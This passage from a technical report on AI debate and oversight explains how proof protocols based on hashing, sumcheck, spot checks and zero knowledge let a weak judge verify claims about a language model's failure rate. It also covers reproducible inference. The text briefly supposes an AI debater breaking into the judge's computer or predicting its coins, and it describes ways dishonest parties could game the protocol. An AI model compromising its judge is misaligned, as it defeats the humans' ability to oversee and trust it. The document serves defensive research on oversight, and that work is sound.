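The protocol works only if the failure set stays the same after the judge draws the hash, so neither side may change the model or reinterpret the standard for failure to fit the target. The judge also has to count every round, including those without an answer. Otherwise, the critic could keep asking for new targets and report only the wins, and even a tiny failure set would eventually produce as many wins as the critic wanted.

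The judge must toss the coins. Babai and Moran observe that this makes it hard for third parties to accept the result. A regulator who reads the transcript later can confirm that the input has the right label and that the model fails on it, but not that the judge chose the target at random. If the judge and the critic colluded, they could have picked the input first and then a target to match. Babai and Moran suggest using a random string that everyone trusts, for example from a radiation counter, or having a committee with at least one honest member toss the coins. Either would suit a safety test that outsiders have to rely on, provided that the random string appears only after the model is final.

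### Secret coins and open ones

The protocol came out of work on counting. Michael Sipser used hashing to reason about the sizes of sets in 1983. Larry Stockmeyer built on Sipser's ideas to show that approximate counting is much easier than exact counting seems to be (Fortnow, 2005, *Beyond NP*). Stockmeyer dealt with problems such as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A randomised algorithm can estimate that number closely if it can query an oracle that correctly answers any question in NP, such as whether some solution has a given label.

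Stockmeyer's algorithm can rely on the oracle's "no" answers, so it can bound the size of a set from above as well as from below. A debater who reports that no failure has the label may be withholding one. The judge can check a failure that the debater presents but not a claim that none exists, so the protocol can prove only that a set is large.

Researchers found a new use for the method in interactive proofs. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a system in which the verifier keeps its random choices, called *private coins*, secret. László Babai independently proposed a system with *public coins*, which the prover sees. He named the verifier Arthur, after the king, and the untrusted prover Merlin, after the wizard. Babai explains in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that in a public-coin proof, Arthur only has to flip coins and evaluate the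 exchange at the end.

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that any private-coin proof can be turned into a public-coin one. This holds even for proofs that rely on secrecy, such as the two-network test from Wu's notes, where a prover who could see the verifier's coins would always answer correctly, even if the networks were the same. According to Babai and Moran, the conversion adds at most two messages and uses a hashing idea that came from Sipser. Babai had also used the idea in his 1985 paper, although the protocol is usually named after Goldwasser and Sipser.

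The two networks show how the conversion works. Complexity theorists call such networks graphs, and *graph non-isomorphism* is the problem of proving that two of them differ by more than the names of their points. Renaming the points of either network in every possible way produces a set of graphs, which should be about twice as large if the networks really differ as if they are the same. A prover can use hashing to show that the set is the larger size.

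Symmetry complicates the count, because renaming the points of a symmetric network often gives the same network back. With three points, a triangle has only one version, while a path, in which one point connects to the other two, has three. The method in the Indian Institute of Science slides is to count pairs, each made of a renamed network and one of its symmetries, meaning a renaming that leaves it unchanged. The triangle's one version has six symmetries, and each of the path's three versions has two, so both networks give six pairs. Any network with n points gives n! pairs. Two networks therefore give n! pairs in total if one is a renaming of the other, and 2 · n! if not.

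The two possible set sizes differ by a factor of exactly two. The verifier sends a hash function and a target value, and the prover has to return a pair that hashes to the target, together with a renaming that connects it to one of the original graphs. The verifier doesn't need to keep anything secret. Fortnow describes the result as part of the best evidence that deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic is inherently easier than the hardest problems in NP.

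The general conversion is more involved. Sudan and Glasser explain it for a private-coin proof with one question and one answer. In the private-coin version, the verifier draws a random string, computes a question from it, and decides whether to accept the prover's answer. In the public-coin version, the prover names both the question and the answer, and proves by hashing that many random strings would have led the verifier to ask that question and accept that answer. The prover must also prove by hashing that there are many such questions, since a single question might account for only a few strings. Sudan and Glasser use a gap that is larger than a factor of two and grows with the length of the strings.

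In this argument, the prover measures the size of the set of random strings on which a verifier accepts. A critic of a model would measure the size of the set of random seeds on which the model fails. In both cases, someone with little time can check any single string or seed, but not all of them.

Public coins have a practical advantage when the prover is an AI debater. A judge who relies on private coins has to keep them secret from a debater that may be able to break into the judge's computer or predict a poor random number generator. The hashing protocol doesn't require this secrecy, because the debater is supposed to see the hash and the target.

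Private coins can help show that a set is small, which the hashing protocol can't do. In a KTH homework exercise, the verifier already holds a secret, random member x0 of the set. The verifier sends a hash and the label of x0, and the prover has to name x0. If the set is small, x0 is probably the only member with that label, and a strong enough prover can identify it. If the set is large, many members share the label and the prover has to guess. With 1,024 labels, an honest prover succeeds more than 99% of the time if the set has ten members, and no prover succeeds more than 1% of the time if it has 102,400.

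A developer could in principle use this to show that a model rarely fails, but the judge would need a random failing input that the developer doesn't know about. If failures are rare, the judge can't find one by sampling, and a failure that a user reported is not a random member of the set. The exercise is therefore most useful where the verifier can produce a member itself. In KTH's example, the verifier picks x0 at random, and the set consists of all inputs that a certain function maps to the same output as x0.

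*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion from private coins to public ones increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. That didn't matter in the original theory, where the prover has unlimited computing power, but an AI debater has to find the failing input that the judge's hash selects with limited computing power.

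## Turning set size into a failure rate, and what it costs the debater

The hashing protocol can prove that a model has an enormous number of failing inputs even if the model hardly ever fails. Suppose every prompt to a chatbot ends with a 40-bit tracking code that the model ignores. If a critic finds one failing prompt, it fails with any code, so the critic has 2^40 failing strings, more than a trillion. When the judge sends a hash and a target, the critic only has to find a code that makes the string hash to the target. With a linear hash, the critic can do this by solving about forty equations, without running the model again. The judge would be right to accept that 2^40 strings fail, but would learn no more about the failure rate than from seeing the original prompt.

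A failure set made of ordinary prompts can also be padded, using variants with extra spaces, different names or an irrelevant last sentence. Cryptographers have a similar problem with signatures. *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments*, by Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues, describes proofs in which a prover convinces a verifier that it holds many pieces of evidence, such as signatures approving a block of blockchain transactions, by showing only a few. If one signer could produce many different signatures for the same message, a few signers could pass for many. Checking the proof for repeated signers wouldn't help, because the prover could keep trying signatures until the few it had to show all came from different people. The scheme therefore needs signatures that each signer can produce in only one way for a given message. Prompts don't have this uniqueness, and nobody can say exactly when two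 of them are the same failure in different words.

### Counting seeds instead of prompts

The judge can avoid this problem by counting the random seeds that lead to a failure. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most modern software for running these models then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the same prompt and seed should always produce the same answer. Other bits of the seed can determine the prompt, for instance by selecting a conversation from an archive.

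The source and the model together are then a program that turns a seed of m random bits into a prompt and an answer. If S is the set of seeds that produce a failure, the failure rate is |S|/2^m.

Padding doesn't change the failure rate. If the source adds a random 40-bit code to each prompt, the seed needs 40 more bits, so |S| and the total number of seeds both grow by a factor of 2^40. A prompt that users rarely send gets a small share of the seeds, however many variants it has. In the three-bit example, most seeds of the source that favors 000 produce 000, which the model handles correctly.

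Complexity theorists have counted random strings in this way from the start. According to Chaidos and colleagues, Sipser and Gács described a protocol in 1983 for proving that an algorithm accepts on many random strings. The verifier sent several hash functions, and the prover had to find two different accepting strings that one of the functions mapped to the same value. Such a pair must exist if the set of accepting strings is large enough, and is very unlikely to if the set is small. Goldwasser and Sipser replaced the matching pair with a single string that hashes to a target.

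If the seeds select from an archive, the proof gives the failure rate for the archived conversations. The protocol can't show whether future users will send similar prompts.

### Eight million trials in one message

With a linear hash, the debater can list every seed that has the target label, so the judge is effectively choosing a block of random trials for the debater to run. No published debate protocol appears to use this. The example below is a new derivation from the set lower bound protocol and the sampling method in Chor and Goldreich's *On the Power of Two-Points Based Sampling*.

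Suppose a critic claims that a model fails at a rate of at least 2^-20 (about one in a million), and the developer claims that the rate is at most 2^-27 (about one in 134 million). Seeds have 100 bits, and the judge uses 77-bit labels.

1. The judge draws a random table A, a random string b and a random target y, and sends them to the critic.
2. The critic solves As + b = y for the seed s. This is a system of 77 equations in 100 unknown bits. Each equation halves the number of possible seeds, which leaves a block of 2^23, or about 8.4 million. The critic can list them by expressing 77 of the bits in terms of the other 23 and trying every combination of those 23.
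3. The critic runs the model on seeds from the block until it finds a failure, and sends that seed to the judge.
4. The judge confirms that the seed satisfies the equations, reruns the model on it and checks whether the result is a failure.

If the critic is right, the block contains 2^23 × 2^-20 = 8 failures on average, and by Chebyshev's inequality, as before, the chance that it contains none is at most 1/8. If the developer is right, the average is at most 1/16, so the chance that the block contains a failure is at most 1/16, whatever the critic does. Finding a failure therefore multiplies the odds of the critic's figure against the developer's by at least 14, and the judge has to check only that one case. With sampling alone, even if the critic is right, the judge would need about three million checks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

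To make the result more reliable, the judge can draw four blocks and accept if the critic finds failures in at least two. This requires the judge to check at most two cases. An honest critic then fails less than 1% of the time, and a false claim succeeds at most about 2% of the time.

The judge's message is less than a kilobyte long, and Chor and Goldreich's method shortens it further. They pick two random numbers r and d below a large prime p, and use the remainders of r + d, r + 2d, r + 3d and so on after division by p as the trials. Any two of these trials are independent, which is enough for the proof. They show that L such trials all miss a set containing a fraction ρ of the numbers with probability at most (1 − ρ)/(ρL). For ρ = 2^-20 and L = 2^23, this is again just under 1/8. Two 100-bit numbers, 25 bytes in all, can therefore specify more than eight million trials.

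Chor and Goldreich used this method to save random bits, and Rubinfeld and Lin teach it for the same purpose. Testing many strings generated from one short hash increases confidence in a randomised algorithm, but the computer has to do all the testing itself. In a debate, the debater does the testing, and random bits are plentiful. The method is useful there because the judge can choose millions of trials without listing them, and the critic has no say in the choice.

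The protocol is a form of random sampling in which the debater reads the sample. In the earlier chatbot scheme, the judge had to draw 40 million conversations and send them all. Here a short message is enough because both sides have the program that turns seeds into prompts and answers.

The judge could also send a random key from which a cryptographic generator would produce the trials, as the verifier does in one version of Chaidos and colleagues' proofs. If the 8.4 million trials then behave as though fully independent, an honest critic has about a 0.03% chance of finding no failure, whereas the linear hash guarantees only that this chance is at most 12.5%. The 0.03% figure relies on an assumption about the generator that the linear hash doesn't need.

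### What the debater has to do

At a failure rate of p, the honest debater needs about 1/p model runs on average to find a failure. In the example, that is about a million runs, or 8.4 million if it has to search the whole block. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In late 2025, OpenRouter's average request had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens, and the service handled about two trillion tokens a day. The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of searching a block that contains eight failures on average.

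| Claimed failure rate | Runs in the block | Equivalent OpenRouter traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-20 (about one in a million) | 8.4 million | 36 minutes |
| 2^-30 (about one in a billion) | 8.6 billion | 26 days |
| 2^-50 | 9 quadrillion | 74,000 years |

A large AI company could run the search at a failure rate of one in a million, and perhaps at one in a billion. The last row is the earlier example of a model that fails on 2^50 of 2^100 seeds. Hashing moves that search from the judge to the debater, but it is still far too long. A critic could shorten it only by finding a pattern in the failing seeds.

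Arnon and Rothblum (2021) contrast Goldwasser and Sipser's computationally demanding conversion with *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover takes polynomial time and the verifier takes little more time than it needs to read the input. The seed protocol comes close to this when failures are as common as one in a million, because the judge does very little work and the debater's work is large but feasible. When failures are much rarer, the protocol is efficient only for the judge.

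The debater also has to predict the judge's verdict on each run, since it can't ask the judge millions of times. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the block produces about 840 false alarms alongside its eight or so real failures, and the debater has to filter out the false alarms before sending anything. If it overlooks half of the real failures, it can find only about four, and its guaranteed chance of winning falls from 7/8 to 3/4.

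The protocol tests whether failures are frequent, not just whether they can be found, so being good at breaking models doesn't help a critic much. Suppose a critic has used an optimisation method to find a billion failing seeds. Each is in the judge's block with probability 2^-77, so the chance that at least one of them is there is about one in 150 trillion.

The published proofs most similar to this protocol, from Chaidos and colleagues, instead show that a prover holds a large collection of valid items. A human judge can decide which items are valid. By their formula, about eleven examples would distinguish a collection of a billion failures from one of half a billion, with less than a 1% chance of error either way. The prover's work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the collection, so the proof is practical for anyone who already has the failures. But a critic could collect a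 billion failures from a model that almost never fails in normal use, because nothing limits which inputs the critic searches.

A critic that knows something about the failures can still save work inside the block, because generating a prompt from a seed usually takes much less compute than running the model on it. If the critic knows that the model fails only on questions about drug doses, and one prompt in a thousand is about doses, it can generate all 8.4 million prompts and run the model only on the 8,400 or so about doses. The judge doesn't need to know about the shortcut, because the seed the critic sends must still be in the block and lead to a failure.

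Methods for estimating the probability of rare events could help a critic decide whether to make a claim. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to repeatedly shift sampling effort to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives. A critic might learn from such an estimate that the rate is near one in a million, but not which seeds in the judge's block fail. To search for those seeds, the critic could adapt the method by abandoning answers that start harmlessly.

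*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a behaviour is very rare, methods that search for inputs triggering it often find none and then estimate its probability as zero. A critic who trusted such an estimate might drop a true claim. The judge shouldn't accept either side's estimate as proof, because checking it could take as much work as making it.

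### Why the debater must have no choices left

The limit of 1/16 on a false claim assumes that the failure set is fixed before the judge draws the block. If the critic can see the block and then choose among 100 readings of "failure", each reading gives up to a 1/16 chance that the block contains a failure, and together these chances can add up to certainty. Choosing among 100 versions of the model or 100 sampling temperatures would help the critic just as much. Chaidos and colleagues likewise require the rule for valid evidence to be fixed before the verifier sends a random key. For a language model, the two sides can publish cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the source program and the sampling settings before the draw. A fingerprint can't fix a standard that depends on human judgment, so they also need to agree on who will judge and by what written rules.

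Even with all of this settled, the same seed can lead to different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different outputs. The model was meant to always choose the most likely token, so the outputs should have been identical.

The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. A small difference in a score can change one token, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting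 a seed controls only the random numbers used for sampling, so rounding differences need a separate remedy. In tests of OpenAI's public interface with fixed seeds, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that outputs still differed, though at only a few token positions.

### Making runs reproducible

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) offers almost exactly the guarantee the seed protocol needs. With the same model weights, sampling settings, hardware and software, its system produces the same tokens for a given prompt and seed, whatever other requests the server is handling. The system processes each prompt separately, then generates answers in batches that it always pads to the same size. Each request also has its own sequence of random numbers. The guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware or software versions.

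Making runs reproducible can take a lot of extra server time for a debater who needs millions of them. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual solution, software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. At the largest reduction, the search would take nearly four times as much server time. Their own system handled 15% to 324% more requests than the usual solution. Other estimates of the slowdown are lower. Cankaya cites a performance loss of about 20% for the Thinking Machines version, and a claim by DeepSeek that its own version loses very little.

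Other systems make different compromises. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, then replays recent ones under fixed conditions and goes back if they don't match. *BlockLock* (2026) proves that its results are identical for a fixed installation, but only when the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the seed can only determine the prompt. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical results on three generations of graphics chips for one common type of calculation, the linear layer. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that image generators have the same problem with batches, and reports no known comparable solution that has been tested on them.

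Cankaya instead keeps the ordinary software. In experiments on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the chip model, weights, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and its results for parts of a small model matched the chips' results exactly. A judge with the weights could therefore check a disputed run without relying on the developer's machines.

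Cankaya proposes that companies record the batch size of each run so that an auditor can repeat it later. That is enough for an audit, but in the seed protocol the two sides must also fix the batch size before the draw. Otherwise, a dishonest critic could try each seed at 64 different batch sizes and report the one that failed. In the worst case, this multiplies the critic's chance of success by 64 and makes the limit of 1/16 meaningless.

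Approximate matching has the same weakness on a larger scale. Karvonen and colleagues propose a statistical check for when exact repetition is impossible. A verifier compares each token of the claimed answer with the one its own copy of the model would have chosen at that point with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. This works well for catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper version of a model, because the errors add up over many tokens. But if a critic could choose between two alternatives at 2% of the tokens in a 600-token answer, or 12 tokens, there would be 4,096 acceptable answers for every seed, and the critic would need only one of them to be a failure. A gap of 128 between the two claimed rates is too small to make up for that.

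The two sides can avoid both problems by defining a failure by the model's output on one reference system, with a particular chip, software version and batch size. The critic may search with faster, less exact software if it confirms the failure on the reference system before sending the seed. It will miss some seeds that fail only on the reference system, which lowers its chance of winning but doesn't make a false claim easier to prove.

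For an agent that browses the web or uses other people's software, the reference system has to include everything the agent interacts with. A website that changes between the critic's run and the judge's can make a real failure disappear. The two sides would need a recorded or simulated environment that responds the same way each time, and the failure rate would then apply to that environment.

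## Proofs that show no failing input, and why they need the code

The hashing protocol and its seed version both end by revealing a failing input, so they can't be used when that input would make the model give a nerve agent recipe. Another method from complexity theory, the *sumcheck protocol*, proves the size of a set without showing any of its members. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced it in 1990. The two sides turn the standard for failure into a polynomial, and the judge checks that polynomial at a random point that isn't an input. This only works if the standard can be written as a formula, which is usually impossible for human judgment.

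### Counting the failures of the three-bit model

The three-bit model from earlier fails when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x3 is 1. To turn this rule into arithmetic, replace "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. The result is

f = x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3.

Since f is 1 on the five failing inputs and 0 on the other three, adding up f over all eight inputs gives |F| = 5. But f also has a value when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1. The two sides work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so each variable can be any whole number from 0 to 100. They could use any prime larger than the number of inputs. With a smaller prime, the count could wrap around to a different number.

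The prover claims that the sum is 5. In the first round, it replaces x1 with a variable X and adds up f over the four settings of x2 and x3. The four terms are 0, 1, X and 1, so it sends the polynomial 2 + X. Setting X = 0 gives the number of failures that start with 0, which is 2, and setting X = 1 gives the number that start with 1, which is 3. The judge confirms that these add up to 5. It then draws a random number, here 7, and the prover has to justify its polynomial's value at 7, which is 9. The next two rounds do the same for x2 and x3.

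| Round | Prover's message | Judge's check | Random challenge | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X | 2 + 3 = 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 7X + 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 10 | 71 |
| 3 | 70 − 69X | 70 + 1 = 71 | 2 | −68, or 33 modulo 101 |

At the end, the judge itself puts the three challenges into the formula. At (7, 10, 2), f is 70 + 2 − 140 = −68, which matches, so the judge accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed six failures. Its first message would have to add up to 6, so it couldn't be 2 + X. It might send 2 + 2X, which equals 16 at the challenge 7, while the true value is 9, so the prover would then have to defend another false number. It could send 14X + 1 and then 70 + X, and both would pass the judge's addition checks. But the last message equals 72 at the challenge 2, and the formula gives 33, so the judge would reject.

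The prover escapes detection only if a challenge falls where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Here both polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1/101 per round and about 3% in total. A larger prime lowers this chance. With 100-bit seeds the prime has to exceed 2^100 anyway, so the chance is negligible unless the polynomial has an enormous degree.

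The judge never sees a failing input. It examines only the point (7, 10, 2), which doesn't correspond to any three-bit string. The count is exact, so the protocol needs no gap between the claimed size and the sizes that the judge must reject. It can also prove that a failure set is small or empty, which hashing can't do, so developers as well as critics could use it.

However, the messages do reveal some information about the failures. From 2 + X the judge learns how many failures start with 0 and how many with 1. A judge who chooses the challenges instead of drawing them at random can learn far more. If the first challenge is 0, the prover next has to prove how many failures start with 0. If the second is also 0, it has to prove how many start with 00. Its last message is then X, which is 1 only when x3 is 1, so the judge learns that 001 is a failing input. Keeping failures hidden requires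 either challenges from a source that the judge doesn't control or extra cryptography that conceals the messages.

### What sumcheck costs

The prover has to add up f over every input to write its first message, however common the failures are. With 100-bit seeds, the seed protocol's critic needed 8.4 million model runs to prove a failure rate of one in a million, while sumcheck would need about 10^30. Sumcheck is feasible only for much smaller input spaces. With 33-bit seeds, for example, the prover would need 8.6 billion runs, which the earlier estimate put at 26 days of OpenRouter's traffic. The arithmetic modulo a prime would require more computation on top of those runs.

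The judge needs f as a formula of low degree. The degree limits how often a false polynomial can agree with the true one and determines how long the prover's messages are. The formula has to describe the model as well as the standard for failure, because whether an input is a failure depends on the model's answer. In principle, the two sides can convert any program into such a formula by giving each step its own variable. For a model with seven billion weights, that means at least seven billion variables per token.

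Some standards for failure are already programs. A test suite can check whether code that a model wrote works, and a program can check a log to see whether an agent opened a forbidden file. In such cases, the shortage of human time that motivated all these protocols disappears, because a computer that can do the membership checks can also check the 40 million random samples that would have taken a person 320 years. A proof is then worthwhile only for other reasons, such as that the judge has much less computing power than the prover, has no access to the model's weights, or is not allowed to see the failing inputs.

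### What a human judge can't answer

When a person's judgment determines what counts as a failure, the judge can find out whether the model failed on 110 by asking that person. It can't ask about (7, 10, 2), because that point has no corresponding prompt for the person to look at.

The eight verdicts on the real inputs do determine a value there, as long as no variable in the polynomial is raised to a power above 1. The value is a weighted sum of the verdicts. At (7, 10, 2), the weights of the failing inputs 001, 011, 101, 110 and 111 are 108, −120, −126, −70 and 140, which again add up to −68. The other three inputs also have nonzero weights, so changing any one of the eight verdicts would change the result. The judge would therefore need all eight verdicts to compute it, or 2^100 verdicts with 100-bit seeds. The prover could supply the value, but the judge would have no way to check it.

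Sumcheck doesn't relativize, because an oracle such as human judgment answers questions about inputs, not about points in between. The single-prover theorem for PSPACE uses the same kind of polynomial, so it doesn't relativize either. With almost any random oracle, there are PSPACE statements that no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time judge. With a second, competing debater, the judge can again verify all PSPACE statements, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one ordinary input.

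Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, turned this into the rule of thumb that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote it as the position of AISI's alignment team. The reason is that people are the judges in most proposals for supervising AI, and nobody can evaluate a person's judgment at points of a finite field.

Irving calls this rule only a heuristic. He has not defined exactly what a non-relativizing result is, and he would welcome an application that breaks the rule, because techniques that don't relativize are often stronger. The rule is meant for messy questions that people have to judge, and other techniques become available if a program can do the judging. Passing the test also isn't enough to make a protocol useful, because an oracle that both sides share represents human intuition and its limits, but not the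 limits of what the AI system can work out.

The hashing protocol passes because the judge computes the hash without help and asks the person one ordinary question, whether the model failed on the input the prover sent. The proof that the prover wins more often when the failure set is large uses only the number of failures, so it would still hold if the failures were scattered at random and no formula described them.

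### Why a single prover has to show a failure

Hashing needs no formula, but it shows a failing input. Sumcheck avoids showing one by using a formula. No protocol with one prover can avoid both the formula and showing a failing input. The short argument for this is a new derivation that uses a standard technique.

Suppose the judge knows about the failure set only through a person's verdicts. A prover truthfully claims that the set is large, and the judge accepts the claim after checking some inputs, none of which is a failure. Now suppose the person finds no fault with anything the model does, so the failure set is empty. A dishonest prover can send the same messages the honest prover sent in the first case. The judge checks the same inputs, is again told that none is a failure, and accepts a false claim.

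Under a sound protocol, the judge can therefore rarely accept a claim without checking a real failure. If the judge accepts true claims at least 99% of the time and false ones at most 1% of the time, it has to check at least one real failure in at least 98% of the runs in which the claim is true. The argument doesn't apply to two debaters, because an honest opponent would object when the claim is false.

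### Spot checks by a single prover

Chen and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for single-prover proofs that do relativize. They had to restrict the kind of claim, because no such proof can cover every computation. They cite *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) for this. The ROM, or random oracle model, is a setting in which everyone can query the same random function. If a computation makes many queries to such an oracle and its result depends on every answer, the judge has to check every answer, so the proof saves no work. Counting failures exactly, or finding whether their number is odd or even, is a computation of this kind, because changing a single verdict changes the result.

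Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the computation is *ε-robust*, which means that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record.
2. The prover shows that the computation reaches the claimed result if the answers in the record are right. A standard cryptographic proof does this without involving the oracle.
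3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, all the spot checks pass with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are false, robustness guarantees that the result is right anyway.

This version protects the judge only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Two other versions protect it against any prover. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the number of oracle queries they need is proportional to σ/ε, where 2^(−σ) is the permitted chance of error. If the questions come in d levels, each depending on the answers before it, they need about d times as many.

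For a claim about failures, the computation gets a verdict on every input, counts the failures and compares the count with a threshold. It is robust only if the count is far from the threshold, measured as a share of all inputs. Suppose the critic claims a failure rate of 10%, and the judge wants to reject rates of 5% or less. With the threshold halfway between them, at 7.5%, wrong verdicts on up to about 2.5% of the inputs don't change the result. So ε is about 0.025, and the judge makes 80 spot checks.

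If the critic instead claims a rate of one in a million, and the judge wants to reject a rate half as large, ε is about one in four million and the judge makes eight million checks. At a minute each, they would take 64 years of full-time work, a fifth of what plain sampling took, for a weaker guarantee. Hashing takes at most 185 checks in both cases, because the number of checks depends on the ratio between the two sizes, not on their difference as a share of all inputs.

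Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional human error but doesn't help with a rare failure. If five people judge each input, a dishonest prover has to falsify at most three answers to change one verdict. But there are five times as many answers, so the share it has to falsify falls to 60% of what it was, and the judge needs more spot checks.

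The judge's computer can also take a long time to run. In the two versions that hold against any prover, its running time includes a term that grows with ε times the number of verdicts. With 2^100 seeds and an ε of one in four million, that term is about 2^78 steps. The cryptographic version avoids it, but in every version the honest prover still has to go through the whole computation.

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that needs a single oracle query and no robustness, but it works only when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that describes its questions and another that describes the answers, and the judge compares the two at a random point. The oracle has to answer at that point, so a human judge is in the same position as with (7, 10, 2). Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a polynomial, but this requires the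 full table of entries, which nobody has for human verdicts.

They see this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate. Human judgment might be close to such an oracle on some narrow questions. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether their protocols would be efficient in practice.

### Hiding the failing input

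If a program can decide what counts as a failure, the prover can go back to hashing and still keep its failing input secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Damgård, Goldreich and Wigderson (1994), in *Hashing Functions can Simplify Zero-Knowledge Protocol Design (too)*, recall that such proofs exist for every statement in NP if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. The statement "the model fails on some seed with this label" is in NP if a program can recognise the failure, because the seed is a short proof that a computer can check.

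The combination below is a new derivation from the hashing protocol and standard zero-knowledge proofs.

1. The two sides set up the hashing protocol as before, but with a program that recognises failures in place of the human judge. A random source supplies the hash and a target label y.
2. The prover finds a failing seed with the label y. Instead of showing it, the prover sends the judge a *commitment* to that seed, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: the judge can't see inside, and the prover can't change the contents.
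3. The prover proves in zero knowledge that the seed in the envelope has the label y and that the program reports a failure on it.

The evidence that the failure set is large is the same as in the ordinary hashing protocol. The hash adds little work to the proof, since each bit of the label is just a sum of seed bits modulo 2.

The proof reveals that a failing seed has the label y, which may be more than the critic wants to disclose. In the example with 100-bit seeds and 77-bit labels, only 8.4 million seeds have the right label, so anyone who has the model can run all of them and find the failure, as the critic did. But this helps an attacker little if failures really are as common as one in a million, because anyone who can run the model freely would find one about as quickly by trying random seeds. Hiding the failing seed is more useful when the judge or the public can't run the model,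 or when failures are so rare that the critic found one only by knowing a pattern. If the model fails on 2^50 of 2^100 seeds and the labels have 51 bits, the 2^49 seeds with the right label are far too many to search.

A dishonest judge could learn more by choosing the hash and the target deliberately. If the first 77 bits of the seed determine the prompt, the judge could use those bits as the label and set the target to match one particular prompt. The judge would then learn whether the model ever fails on that prompt by seeing whether the prover can answer.

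Damgård and colleagues addressed this kind of problem by having the two sides choose the random challenge together. The verifier sends a hash function, the prover replies with a random label, and the verifier randomly picks a challenge that hashes to that label. An honest verifier gets an almost uniformly random challenge whatever the prover does, and a dishonest verifier can't force a particular challenge on an honest prover. But for a 200-bit challenge that is within about 2% of uniform, the verifier can still choose among roughly 10^17 strings for each label. A public source of random bits, such as the radiation counter that Babai and Moran suggested, leaves neither side any choice over the challenge.

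### Zero-knowledge proofs of software flaws

Security researchers have a similar problem when they find a flaw in widely used software. Attackers can use the details if they are published, but the vendor may ignore the problem if no one else is told. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets a researcher prove that a public program has a flaw without revealing the input that triggers it. The tool converts the program into instructions for a simple simulated computer, adds a flag that turns on when a flaw occurs, and produces a circuit that checks the entire run. The researcher then proves in zero knowledge that some input leads to a valid run with the flag on.

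They tested it on three flaws that were already public, using a machine with 128 processor cores.

| Program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter for the Game Boy Advance | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, a cryptographic library | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

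The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. In the proof, a server handles a public login request whose password the researchers have marked as sensitive. It then handles a malicious request from someone else, which is kept secret from the verifier, and sends that password back in reply. The verifier learns only that data leaks, what kinds of instructions carry it, and upper limits on the lengths of the run and the malicious request.

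A proof like this establishes only that at least one failing input exists, without revealing it. Adding the label condition from the hashing protocol would make it evidence that the program fails on many inputs.

The tool works because a few lines of code can define the flaws. Writing outside an allotted block of memory is an error whatever the program is for. A leak is harder to define. Cuéllar and colleagues label each password with its connection, and report a leak when data with that label goes out on a different connection. They designed the check to miss some real leaks so that it would never report a false one, since a verifier would gain little from learning that a program *may* leak. A critic who wants to prove that failures are common could do the same, because a standard that overlooks some failures still gives a valid lower bound as long as it raises no false alarms.

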